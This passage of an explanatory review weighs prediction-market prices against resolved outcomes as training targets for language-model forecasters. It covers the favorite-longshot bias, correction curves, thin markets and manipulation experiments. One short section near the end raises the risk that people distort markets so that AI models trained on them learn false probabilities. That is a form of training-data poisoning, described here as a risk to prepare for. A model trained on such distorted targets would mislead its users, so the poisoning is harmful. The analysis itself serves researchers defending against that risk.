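Lee and colleagues explored the crossover in a simulation based on their SpaceX question. Someone asks in December whether a launch will succeed, an early test takes place in February, and the final result arrives in March. The test succeeds with probability π. The launch then succeeds with probability β after a good test and α after a bad one, so the true probability in December is

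p = (1 − π)α + πβ.

The simulated market sets its prices from distorted versions of α, β and π. Each distortion has a "biased" part, which represents errors that even expert forecasters share, and an "unbiased" part, which depends on who happened to participate. For each of N similar events, the simulation generates a December price, a February price and an outcome. Lee and colleagues average each over the N events and measure each average's squared distance from p.

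They ran this with three combinations of noise. December prices came closest to p when there were few events, and outcomes came closest when there were many. Increasing the shared bias reduced the number of events needed for outcomes to come closest, as the formula predicts. February prices fell in between, and were sometimes closest for a moderate number of events, particularly when the market had misjudged the chance of a good test.

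As a hypothetical example, let α be 0.20, β 0.80 and π 0.50, so that p is 0.50. If traders overestimate π at 0.60 but are right about the rest, the December price is 0.56, and the average outcome becomes a more accurate estimate of p after 69 events. By February the test result is known, so the mistake about π no longer matters. The price is then 0.80 or 0.20, with an expected value of 0.50, and the average February price becomes more accurate than the December price after only 25 events.

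Lee and colleagues chose their settings to illustrate different kinds of noise, so the simulation doesn't show where the crossover lies in real markets. It also averages numbers instead of training a model. Because the noise applies to the logarithm of each probability, the "unbiased" part is slightly biased. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale would raise an average of 0.30 to about 0.314.

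They advise using prices for questions with few similar cases in the training data and outcomes for questions with many. To follow this advice, a researcher has to decide which cases count as similar.

### What counts as a comparable question

A language model might train on 10,000 different questions rather than 233 identical ones, and what it learns from one can change its forecasts on all the others. The relevant N therefore depends on what the model is learning. It can learn from nearly every question that dramatic events mostly don't happen before the deadline, so outcomes should work well as targets for this. Only a handful of questions can show how one country's coalition parties behave after losing a vote, and for that prices are probably the better target.

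If a model had to learn k unrelated probabilities from N outcomes, each would get roughly N/k of them, and the crossover would rise from N* to about k × N*. With a bias of 0.03 and probabilities near 0.30, 10,000 outcomes would be enough for about 43 separate probabilities, which is very few for all of politics, economics and sport.

But a language model knows a great deal about these subjects before it trains on forecasting. Training may mainly improve how it weighs evidence, as the swapped-evidence test by Ye and colleagues suggests. If that skill is similar across topics, k could be small, though nobody seems to have measured it.

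Evidence is mixed on whether training on one kind of question improves forecasts on another. Turtel's group trained a model on machine-written questions, and the improvement carried over to questions from Metaculus. But Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Manifold and found almost no improvement on open-ended questions, where the model has to supply the answer itself. Training on 10,000 questions of each type improved results on both. Counting every resolved question toward N can therefore exaggerate how much a model has learned about the kinds of questions its users care about.

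A pricing error is easier to correct when it is the same across topics. If traders overprice events by the same amount on every topic, researchers can pool all 10,000 outcomes and estimate the bias to within about half a percentage point. They could then subtract it from the prices and train on the result, even for topics with few resolved questions. An error confined to one country's elections is much harder to correct, because the relevant outcomes may take decades to accumulate.

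Researchers have studied similar corrections in distillation. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that adjusts the student's loss for the teacher's bias. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) finds that a biased teacher removes only part of the noise in training, and that a correction based on the true labels could remove the rest. In forecasting, the true labels are resolved outcomes, so correcting prices still requires waiting for some events to resolve.

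### Outcomes that depend on the same event

The crossover formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but forecasting questions often depend on the same event, such as an election or war. Suppose 100 questions concern policies that each have a 50% chance if one party wins an election and a 10% chance if the other does. If the parties are equally likely to win, each policy has a probability of 0.30. After the election, either about 50% or about 10% of the questions will resolve yes, so the average outcome will differ from 0.30 by about 0.20 in either case. The 100 outcomes therefore estimate the average probability only about as precisely as five independent outcomes would.

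Prices are much less affected. If traders mistakenly gave the first party a 55% chance, they would price each policy at 0.32, an error of 0.02.

In general, if the average correlation between pairs of outcomes is ρ, then N outcomes are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large N becomes, this can't exceed 1/ρ. In the policy example, ρ is 0.19 and the ceiling is 5.25.

Even a very small average correlation can prevent outcomes from overtaking a price. With a true probability of 0.30 and a constant price of 0.33, these are the numbers of questions needed:

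| Average correlation ρ | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 233 |
| 0.002 | 437 |
| 0.004 | 3,486 |
| 0.005 | No number is enough |

When questions cover many unrelated events, the average correlation can be low even if questions about the same event, such as a war, are closely related. Suppose that 1,000 questions cover 20 events, with 50 questions on each, and that outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 within an event and none between events. The questions are then worth 64 independent outcomes. More questions about the same 20 events would add very little, so reaching 233 would take 74 events with 50 questions each. Repeated forecasts of one event, as in *AlphaBet*, also add very little.

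Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe this problem in tests of forecasting models. The result of the 2024 US presidential election influenced the answers to many test questions, so a model could improve its chance of ranking first by betting heavily on one candidate. They suggest testing models on several periods with different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates, so that the election is uncertain in only one period.

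Training on several periods would help for the same reason, but it is harder because a model's knowledge cutoff often limits researchers to a year or two of events. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic questions from a boom may forecast badly in a downturn. Thousands of outcomes from one boom would still provide little more than one observation of how booms end.

Even outcomes on different topics can share a cause. Paleka and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic affected virtually all questions about the real world. On 1 January 2020, traders could reasonably have given a low probability to the Tokyo Olympics being postponed that year. A model trained on that price would have learned to give such events a low probability, while a model trained on outcomes from 2020 would have learned to predict upheaval in sport, travel and the economy all at once.

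## The favorite-longshot bias and what a model learns from it

Traders' mistake about the Tokyo Olympics may never recur, but some pricing errors recur across thousands of unrelated events. The best known is the favorite-longshot bias, in which traders overprice unlikely outcomes and underprice likely ones. Adding more prices to a training set does not average out such an error, so a model trained on prices can learn it.

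Richard Griffith reported the bias in American horse racing in 1949. Snowberg and Wolfers's *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010) analyzed the official records of all 6.4 million starts by racehorses in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer, which return a profit of at least $100 per dollar if they win, lost about 61% of the money staked. Betting at random lost 23%, partly because the track keeps a share of every pool, while always backing the favorite lost only 5.5%. Returns in Britain and Australia show much the same pattern, although bookmakers set the odds in Britain. Races in Hong Kong are one of the few known exceptions.

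### Why longshots cost too much

Economists have long disagreed about whether bettors misjudge small probabilities or judge them correctly and enjoy the risk. Suppose a horse with a true chance p of winning has odds of O/1. If bettors enjoy risk, the odds settle where

p · U(O) = 1,

where U(O) is the value a bettor places on winning O dollars, on a scale where losing the bet is worth 0 and not betting is worth 1. If bettors care only about expected winnings but misjudge probabilities, the odds settle where

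π(p) · (O + 1) = 1,

where π(p) is the probability they perceive. Bets on single winners can't separate the two theories, because a suitable choice of U or of π will fit any pattern of returns.

Snowberg and Wolfers separated them with exactas, which are bets on which horses finish first and second, in order. If two horses are at 4/1 and 9/1, the second equation implies that bettors perceive their chances of winning as 1/5 and 1/10. If the 4/1 horse wins, the perceived chance that the other comes second is 0.10/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125, assuming that the race for second place works like a race without the winner. The perceived chance of the exacta is then 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.025, which means odds of 39/1. Reversing the order gives 44/1. Both match the average odds they found for such pairs.

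If bettors instead enjoy long odds, they should accept as poor a return on a 39/1 exacta as on a 39/1 horse, even though neither horse in the exacta is much of a longshot. Across 197,551 exactas, the misjudgment theory predicted the price more accurately than the theory that bettors like risk 57.9% of the time. For trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, the figure was 71.1%.

The test supports only the version of the misjudgment theory in which bettors assess a combined bet one step at a time. If they misjudged the chance of the whole combination directly, the exacta odds would look the same as if they had a taste for risk. Neither theory fits well when both horses have long odds.

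A third explanation is private information. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) describes a model by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen in which the odds reflect each horse's share of the money but not how many informed people bet on it. Suppose two horses seem equally good, and each bettor gets an independent tip that is right 60% of the time and bets a dollar on it. If 3 of 5 bettors back the same horse, it has 60% of the money and a 60% chance of winning. If 15 of 25 back it, it still has 60% of the money, but its chance is now 88%, because it has five more tips than the other horse instead of one more. The other horse has 40% of the money but only a 12% chance.

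With few bettors, luck can reverse the bias. If 4 of the 5 bettors back one horse, it has 80% of the money but a 77% chance of winning. The theory applies better to betting pools than to exchanges, because a trader on an exchange can see that the price is still 60 cents and buy more.

A fourth explanation is that traders must tie up money until a contract settles. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, its contract settles in a year, and traders could earn 5% on their money elsewhere. A No share has an expected payoff of $0.98, so they would pay at most 0.98/1.05, or about $0.933. The Yes price can therefore stay near 7 cents, more than three times the true probability, without giving anyone a reason to bet against it. If the contract settles in ten days, the Yes price can stay only as high as about 2.1 cents.

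Lionel Page and Robert Clemen offered this explanation in 2013 for prices on InTrade, an early prediction market. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that Page and Clemen found the bias in contracts far from closing but no significant errors near closing.

### The bias on Kalshi and Polymarket

Bürgi and colleagues found a favorite-longshot bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They used only prices from the last ten days before closing, so having money tied up for long can't explain the bias. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. These returns include the fee that Kalshi charged traders who accepted someone else's offer. Those traders lost 31.5% per contract on average, compared with 9.6% for traders who posted offers and waited.

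The bias appeared in all five quintiles of trading volume, including the highest, and weakened somewhat in 2025. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced it with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

On Polymarket, the size of the bias depends on how one averages the returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analyzed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. For each purchase in a market that had settled, they calculated the return from holding the shares to the end. They then averaged the returns in three ways:

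| What gets equal weight | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | +0.83% |
| Each market | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.28% |
| Each parent event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.39% |

A parent event is a group of related markets, such as the contracts on each candidate in an election. Longshots did worse in events with many markets, each of which counts only once in the last row, and in events that attracted the most longshot money, which dominate the first row. Longshots were therefore profitable in the average event, even though the average dollar spent on them may have lost money. The interval in the first row includes zero loss.

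The equal-market loss also depends on the sample. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only markets scheduled to close at least 90 days before the end of their data, that loss became a gain of 30.7%, while the loss per dollar spent in the same markets was 24.4%.

Politics and cryptocurrency showed the classic bias most consistently. Political longshots lost 16.3% when markets were weighted equally and 46.2% when weighted by dollars spent. Sports made up more than half of the settled markets but showed no such bias. Sports longshots gained 2.4% or 18.1%, depending on the weighting, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Weather longshots lost 25.2% under one weighting and gained 24.7% under the other.

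None of the four explanations fits all of this evidence. With markets weighted equally, the largest errors were in the middle of the price range, whereas if people misjudge small probabilities, the largest errors should be near 0 and 1. Shares bought at around 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at around 60 to 65 cents won 7.3 points more often. No price bin below 10 cents had an error above 0.53 points.

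Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for a taste for risk by identifying accounts that had bought unusually many longshots over six months. In the following month, these accounts lost 22.0% on longshots, compared with 20.3% for the others. They conclude that no group of especially loss-prone gamblers sustains the bias. But everyone who buys the same contract at the same price has the same expected return, whatever their motive, so similar losses don't rule out a taste for risk.

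The data also don't support the theory that longshots are overpriced because betting against them ties up money. In some Polymarket events with several possible winners, one dollar can back a Yes share on each of them, so betting against longshots takes less cash. Under this theory, longshots in those events should be closer to fair value, but bets on them lost 25.8% of the money spent, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. The two groups contain different events, so this doesn't show that making it cheaper to bet against longshots causes larger losses. The private-information theory has some support, since the largest losses, 28.7%, were in the markets with the most previous trading.

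### Changes in the last hours

In daily temperature markets, the bias can change within two days. Qiu and Qiu followed 2,189 Polymarket events in ten cities, each divided into contracts for different ranges of the day's maximum temperature. Contracts below 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points 48 hours before the temperature peak. This error disappeared as the peak approached, and longshots were slightly underpriced 3 to 9 hours before it.

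Favorites then became overpriced, and six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were about 10 points too expensive. The classic bias makes favorites too cheap, so correcting for it would have made these prices less accurate. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders become overconfident once they have ruled out most temperatures, but they would need data on individual traders to test this.

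Sports prices change in the opposite direction. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of professional basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices were close to calibrated between half an hour and four hours before the market closed. But in the last ten minutes, hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people with losing bets overpay for the other side to limit their losses. This explanation doesn't fit the data well, because extra demand for the leading team would make its contracts too expensive, but they were too cheap.

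Some of the late distortion may come from the way Moshrefi grouped the trades. Moshrefi counted the last ten minutes back from the market's close, which coincides with the end of the game, and nobody knows in advance when a game will end. If a trailing hockey team scores to force overtime, trades made just before the goal no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The last-ten-minutes group will therefore contain too many games in which the trailing team failed to recover.

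Moshrefi also studied parlays, which combine bets on several games and pay only if all of them win. A parlay of three independent 50-cent bets should cost 12.5 cents. Kalshi's parlays cost more than the product of the separate prices, and the gap grew with the number of games, even though the separate prices were well calibrated. A model trained on parlay prices would learn to overestimate the chance that several things all happen.

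### From a betting loss to a forecasting error

A model trained on market prices learns the average price of the questions it can't tell apart, so how much of the bias it learns depends on how well it can distinguish them. Suppose half of its questions have a price of 0.05 and a true probability of 0.04, and the other half have a price of 0.95 and a true probability of 0.96. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will answer 0.50 to all of them, which is right on average because the errors cancel. A model that can tell them apart will learn 0.05 and 0.95, each of which is off by 0.01. Better evidence therefore makes the model more accurate overall, but it also makes the model learn more of the bias.

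To estimate the error, suppose the average losses on Polymarket longshots apply to a contract priced at exactly 5 cents. A buyer who loses 19.35% on average gets back 5 × (1 − 0.1935) = 4.03 cents, so the event must happen about 4.0% of the time. With the 6.30% loss, it happens about 4.7% of the time.

The table shows what follows if a model learns to answer 5%. The last column gives the number of comparable, independent questions needed for outcomes to become a better target than prices. The Kalshi row uses a straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to prices and outcomes before fees, because their 60% loss figure covers all contracts priced from 1 to 10 cents.

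| Source of the estimate | Event rate at 5 cents | Relative error of a 5% forecast | Added Brier score | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, equal parent events | 5.2% | 4% too low | 0.000004 | 11,800 |
| Polymarket, equal markets | 4.7% | 7% too high | 0.00001 | 4,500 |
| Polymarket, equal dollars | 4.0% | 24% too high | 0.00009 | 410 |
| Kalshi, fitted line | 3.4% | 46% too high | 0.00025 | 135 |
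| Polymarket politics, equal dollars | 2.7% | 86% too high | 0.0005 | 49 |

The assumption behind the Polymarket rows is rough, because the average longshot share cost only 1.17 cents. Excluding purchases at 2 cents or less changes the loss per dollar to 23.75%, with an interval that excludes zero, and the equal-market loss to 4.12%. At a price of 5 cents, these losses would imply event rates of 3.8% and 4.8%, close to those in the table.

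Longshots can also lose money on average while winning more often than their prices imply. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and wins 0.5% of the time, while another costs 8 cents and wins 9% of the time. Their returns are −50% and +12.5%, an average loss of almost 19%, yet on average they win 0.25 percentage points more often than their prices imply. On Polymarket, with markets weighted equally, longshots lost 6.30% but won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. A Brier reward depends on errors in probability, so betting losses alone can be misleading about what a model will learn. However, shares priced from about 4 to 50 cents did win less often than their prices implied.

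In every row of the table, the error raises the Brier score very little. Even in the equal-dollar case, answering 5% instead of 4.0% adds less than 0.0001, far too little to notice in any of the training experiments described so far. The log score worsens by about 0.001, so switching to it wouldn't make the error much easier to detect.

The relative error matters more when a rare event is very costly. Suppose a company can spend $4.5 million to prevent a loss of $100 million. At a probability of 5%, the precaution saves $5 million on average and is worth buying. At 4%, it saves only $4 million, which is less than it costs, so a forecast error of one percentage point reverses the decision.

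Small errors on longshots can also add up to a large error on the favorite. Suppose ten minor candidates trade at 5 cents each and the favorite at 50, so the prices total a dollar. If each minor candidate's true chance is 4%, the favorite's is about 60%. A model that learned the favorite's price would be about 10 points too low, which adds about 0.01 to its expected Brier score on that contract, roughly 100 times what the error on any one longshot adds.

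The middle of the price range may therefore matter more for training than the extremes. An error of 7.3 points at a price of about 0.62 adds 0.005 to the Brier score, and outcomes become a better training target than prices after only about 40 comparable questions. Errors at prices between 0.30 and 0.70 are the main concern for researchers who want better average scores, though longshots matter more for those who want to forecast disasters.

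For rare events, however, outcomes are a better target only if the labels are very accurate. If an automated judge gets 2% of its answers wrong, as in the illustration based on Bosse and colleagues' audit, an event with a 4.0% chance will seem to happen 5.9% of the time. That error is in the same direction as the market's and almost twice as large. Judges may make fewer mistakes when an event plainly didn't happen, but a researcher would need to check this before replacing prices with machine-labeled outcomes.

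### Correcting prices before training

Researchers can try to remove the bias by fitting a correction curve to settled contracts and applying it to prices before using them as targets. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fits such curves to Kalshi and Polymarket trades with logistic recalibration:

log[P/(1 − P)] = a + b · log[m/(1 − m)]

where P is the corrected probability, m is the market price, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the outcomes. If a is 0 and b is 1, the price needs no correction. A positive a raises every probability. A value of b above 1 moves probabilities away from one half, which corrects the classic bias, and a value below 1 moves them toward it.

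For political contracts on Kalshi between a week and a month before closing, Le estimates the slope b at 1.83. If we ignore a, that slope would raise the price of 0.62 in the Trump example to a target of 0.71. The Trump contract traded on Polymarket, where Le's average slope for political contracts is 1.45, which gives a target of 0.67. A model would learn noticeably different forecasts from the original price and these two adjusted targets.

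The Kalshi slopes vary widely by subject and by time to closing:

| Category | Last hour | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A single curve would therefore correct some prices in the wrong direction. Le uses a more flexible method that assumes only that higher prices mean higher probabilities, and finds that a 75-cent contract corresponds to a probability of 0.886 in politics but 0.691 in weather. Averaging the two curves would leave political forecasts too low and raise weather forecasts that are already too high.

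Fitting separate curves for every subject and horizon requires many more outcomes. Le divides Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, horizon and trade size, and the smallest weather group has only 472 trades. Trades on the same contract share one outcome, so that group has fewer than 472 independent observations. By Le's more cautious estimate, about half of the variation in slopes between groups is noise. Pulling each group's slope partway toward the overall average would make sense, especially in small groups.

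Measuring the bias takes the most data when events are rare. Measuring it at 5 cents to within half its size takes four times the crossover number, or about 1,650 independent contracts if the event rate is 4.0% and 18,000 if it is 4.7%. Kalshi and Polymarket have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, but many depend on the same events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had data on longshot purchases in 576,084 markets and still couldn't rule out that the purchases broke even.

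Logistic recalibration needs less data because it assumes that one slope applies at every price, but that assumption can be badly wrong for longshots. Le fits the curves to prices between 5 and 95 cents. A slope of 1.83, again without the intercept a, would turn a price of 5 cents into a probability of about 0.5%. Losses on Polymarket's political longshots imply a win rate of 2.7%, more than five times as high. If 2.7% is closer to the truth, the correction would replace an overestimate of 2.3 percentage points with an underestimate of about 2.2. Researchers who care about rare events should check the curve separately at low prices.

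The contracts used to fit the curve should also resemble the training questions. Levy trained on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest volume, so the return per dollar spent probably reflects the bias in that experiment better than a return that weights markets equally. If researchers instead take one contract from each election, they should give each parent event equal weight.

Weighting may also help explain why studies of Kalshi disagree. Le finds that the bias is strongest in politics, while Bürgi and colleagues find no clear difference between the errors on cheap and expensive political contracts. Le uses individual trades, so heavily traded contracts count for more, whereas Bürgi and colleagues use at most one price per contract per day. Their data also end eight months earlier, in April 2025.

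Researchers should also avoid choosing prices by counting back from the end of an event. A curve fitted to Moshrefi's prices from the last ten minutes of hockey games would turn a 40-cent price into a probability near zero, although traders at the time couldn't have known the game was about to end. Counting from the market's opening or a fixed date avoids this problem.

Even a carefully fitted curve may add little. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to weather contracts from December to May and tested it on 310 events in July. Log loss fell only from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and none of their three accuracy measures improved significantly. They explain that most weather prices were already close to calibrated and that the large errors affected only a small group of expensive contracts. They also used one curve for all horizons, so it could not treat longshots two days ahead differently from favorites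 in the final hours.

A correction for the bias is most likely to work in new markets if the cause of the bias is also present there. If tied-up money causes the bias, the correction should shrink as settlement approaches and grow when interest rates rise. If traders misjudge small probabilities, the correction may change as more experienced traders enter the market. The weaker bias on Kalshi in 2025 could be an early sign of this change, or it could reflect the arrival of sports contracts that year. Without knowing the cause, researchers would have to keep refitting the curve to recently settled contracts.

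## Thin trading, manipulation and prices set by machines

A correction curve can fix only errors that recur across many markets, so it can't fix a price that is wrong because of one careless trade or because nobody has traded since relevant news came out. Such prices are most common in thin markets, where so few people trade, or so little money is at stake, that a single order can set the price.

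### Prices that match nobody's belief

Suppose a share last traded at 0.20 on Monday, and a court ruling on Tuesday makes the event likely. Until someone trades again, the last recorded price stays at 0.20. A model that reads about the ruling and answers 0.70 gets a price reward of −0.25, while a model that ignores the ruling and answers 0.20 gets the maximum reward of 0.

Current quotes avoid this problem if traders keep them up to date, but they can be far apart. If the best bid is 0.30 and the best ask is 0.38, a trader who thinks the probability is between the two would expect to lose money by trading at either price. The quotes are consistent with any probability in that range, and using the midpoint of 0.34 is only a convention.

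These choices can produce very different targets for the same question. Take an imaginary contract on whether a minister will resign by the end of the year. A damaging story appears at noon, and these are the day's only trades:

| Time | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 11:00 | 500 | 0.27 |
| 15:00 | 10 | 0.42 |

At 18:00 the best bid is 0.30 and the best ask is 0.38. The last trade gives a target of 0.42 and the midpoint gives 0.34. The volume-weighted price is

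(1,000 × 0.24 + 500 × 0.27 + 10 × 0.42)/1,510 = 0.25.

Small trades have little effect on the volume-weighted price, but here that price mostly reflects what people thought before the story. The last trade came after the story but was for only $4.20. If a model answers 0.25, 0.34 and 0.42 on three attempts, a different answer earns the highest reward under each target.

Polymarket would display 0.34, because the gap between the quotes is eight cents. If the cheapest seller withdrew and the next offer was 0.41, the gap would exceed ten cents and the site would show the last trade price instead. The displayed price would jump to 0.42 without any new trade or news.

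On Manifold, a program called an automated market maker sets the first price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains that the program holds a reserve of Yes and No shares, and that in the standard case the price of Yes equals its No shares divided by all its shares. A market commonly opens with equal reserves, and therefore at 0.50, whatever the question. If the program starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, a trader must spend about 105 units of play money to raise the price to 0.55.

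A price near 0.50 may mean that traders consider the event a toss-up or that hardly anyone has traded. Suppose a model can't tell the two apart, and a tenth of its training questions still have an opening price of 0.50. If the true probability for every question is 0.10 and the other prices are correct, the average target is 0.14.

Wash trading can distort a market's price and its apparent activity. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe define it as trading meant to create the appearance of activity without really changing who bears the risk. For example, if the best bid is 0.10 and the best ask is 0.90, one person with two accounts could sell themselves a share at 0.80 without trading against anyone else's order. Because the gap between bid and ask is wider than ten cents, Polymarket would then display 0.80.

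Estimates of how common wash trading is differ widely. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded purchases by accounts that dealt mostly with one or two others, which removed 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money. Many of those accounts may be innocent, since a newcomer who has made only one trade would also be excluded. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that about a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading.

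*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports a median wash-trading share of zero in all eight of its market categories. The overall share could still be high if most wash trading happens in a minority of markets. The paper also shows that volume figures depend on which records are counted. Polymarket's first exchange recorded $60.9 billion of trading, but excluding records in which the platform's own routing accounts appear as traders reduces the total to $28.6 billion.

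### Trading volume and accuracy

The 2024 US elections offer some evidence that thin markets forecast badly. Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the poll-based models in the presidential battleground states, but Crane and Strumpf found the opposite in 24 contracts on House districts. Kalshi opened these contracts six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Their prices had a worse Brier score (0.241) than the forecasts from the site FiveThirtyEight (0.192), and a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight could have made money betting against the market. But these were only 24 contracts from one election, and they had less than a week to attract informed traders.

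A market can also have many traders who each bet little money. PredictIt, a US exchange, limits each trader to $850 per contract. Its Brier score for the 2024 presidential race was 0.219, worse than the markets without such a cap but better than the poll-based models. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap stops profit-seeking traders from betting enough to set the price. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, so political preferences seem to have influenced trading.

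Across Polymarket as a whole, Qin and Yang analyzed 1.2 billion trades and found that markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices had lower (better) Brier scores. They suggest that niche markets attract specialists while popular ones attract casual bettors. But Brier scores also depend on how predictable the events are, so niche markets may score better because they cover easier questions. Qin and Yang also found higher Brier scores in markets with more "toxic" order flow, meaning one-sided trading that often indicates that some traders know more than others.

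Large trades don't guarantee better prices either. In political markets on Kalshi, Le found that prices were even more compressed toward 50% when trades were large. The pattern was weaker on Polymarket and depended on which version of the data Le used. Bürgi and colleagues similarly found that longshots on Kalshi were overpriced at every level of trading volume.

### The cost of keeping only busy markets

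Researchers usually deal with thin markets by setting a minimum volume or number of traders. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested language models on Manifold questions with at least 75 traders. Removing ambiguous and personal questions left 208 that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. Only 48 resolved late enough that none of the models could have learned the answer in training, and a further search found 46 more. Douven also checked Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus, but none had enough suitable questions from the required period.

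The threshold of 75 traders is high for Manifold. Markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's sample averaged 27 traders at the time of their experiment, even though the sample excluded markets with fewer than 10. Training requires far more questions than Douven's test did, so losing the questions below a similar threshold would be a serious problem.

Volume filters also change the mix of topics. The averages in this table come from dividing the money that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe recorded on Polymarket by the number of markets in each category:

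| Category | Share of markets | Share of money | Average per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 4.9% | 28.5% | $225,000 |
| Culture | 2.6% | 4.3% | $64,000 |
| Technology | 0.7% | 1.1% | $60,000 |
| Finance | 2.8% | 3.4% | $47,000 |
| Crypto | 33.6% | 25.2% | $29,000 |
| Sports | 52.2% | 36.8% | $27,000 |
| Weather | 3.2% | 0.7% | $8,000 |

A few enormous markets raise some of these averages, so the averages don't show exactly how many contracts would pass a given threshold. But a high threshold would probably keep a much larger share of political contracts than of weather contracts. The model would then train mostly on questions that attract money, while its users might want forecasts about drug trials or local planning decisions.

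Political markets also had the strongest favorite-longshot bias that Le found on Kalshi. Filtering by volume could therefore make prices less noisy but more biased on average.

Counting all trading over a market's life towards the threshold can also bias the sample. A contract on a minister's resignation may attract little interest until a scandal breaks after the forecast date, then pass the threshold because of the later trading. The filter would drop questions that stayed quiet but keep those that became dramatic after the forecast date, so the sample would probably contain too many surprises. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the trading before the forecast date.

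Researchers can instead filter by quote quality, requiring a recent trade and a narrow bid-ask spread on the forecast date. Filtering on the spread requires some care, given Qin and Yang's result.

### Attempts to move a price

People have long tried to influence betting markets, and politicians have bet on themselves to look more likely to win. It is hard to tell from historical cases whether this worked, because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. Even the attempt can be hard to identify. In 2024 the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained Trump's high price on Polymarket. According to Crane and Strumpf, Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the identity and motive of the trader responsible were known.

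Experiments avoid this difficulty by moving prices at random. In a 1998 study that Rasooly and Rozzi describe, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But canceling the bets helped reverse the effect, and races give bettors little time to be misled.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups, then raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five points or did nothing. This created a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the raised and lowered groups, which other traders closed only slowly:

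| Time after the bets | Remaining gap | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop trading before they have completely undone such a move. They may also take the new price as evidence that someone knows something they don't. In a simulation, 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs reversed about 40% of the move, while traders who adopted the market price as their belief reversed none of it.

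Busier markets recovered faster. Within a week, traders reversed 33% of the move in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. Even in the busiest quarter of markets, they reversed only 37%, so most of the distortion remained. Prices also recovered faster when Metaculus listed the same question (47% compared with 23%), perhaps because traders had another estimate to consult, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

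Traders might be more careful with real money than with Manifold's play money, which at the time could be exchanged only for charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, raising or lowering each price by four points. The prices again partly recovered, but those in the raised group stayed above those in the lowered group throughout the week or so of observation. The average bet cost $15.72.

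If the prices from the main experiment had been used as training targets, the random pushes would have added noise but little bias, because they went in both directions. Someone who pushed every price on one topic upward would create a shared bias that the model would learn. This would have been cheap in the Manifold markets that Rasooly and Rozzi studied, because they excluded any market where moving the price by five points would have cost more than the equivalent of $2.

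### Distorting a market to influence a model

Lee and colleagues warn that people may create or distort markets because they know developers will train AI on them. They present this as a risk to prepare for and don't report a case of it. They also cite reports that attempts to manipulate Polymarket's odds on the US presidential election failed.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, give an idea of how much money such an attempt might take. They studied 44,976 "dislocations" from 2024 and 2025, meaning price moves of at least five points with unusually heavy trading in one direction. They then searched 6,990 news articles for sentences that quoted a market's odds.

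In the days after a dislocation, articles quoted that market's odds about 33% more often than in its ordinary weeks. The price moves may not have caused the coverage, because the same event could have prompted both the trading and the articles. The pattern also doesn't establish manipulation, since it would also appear if well-informed people had traded before journalists published.

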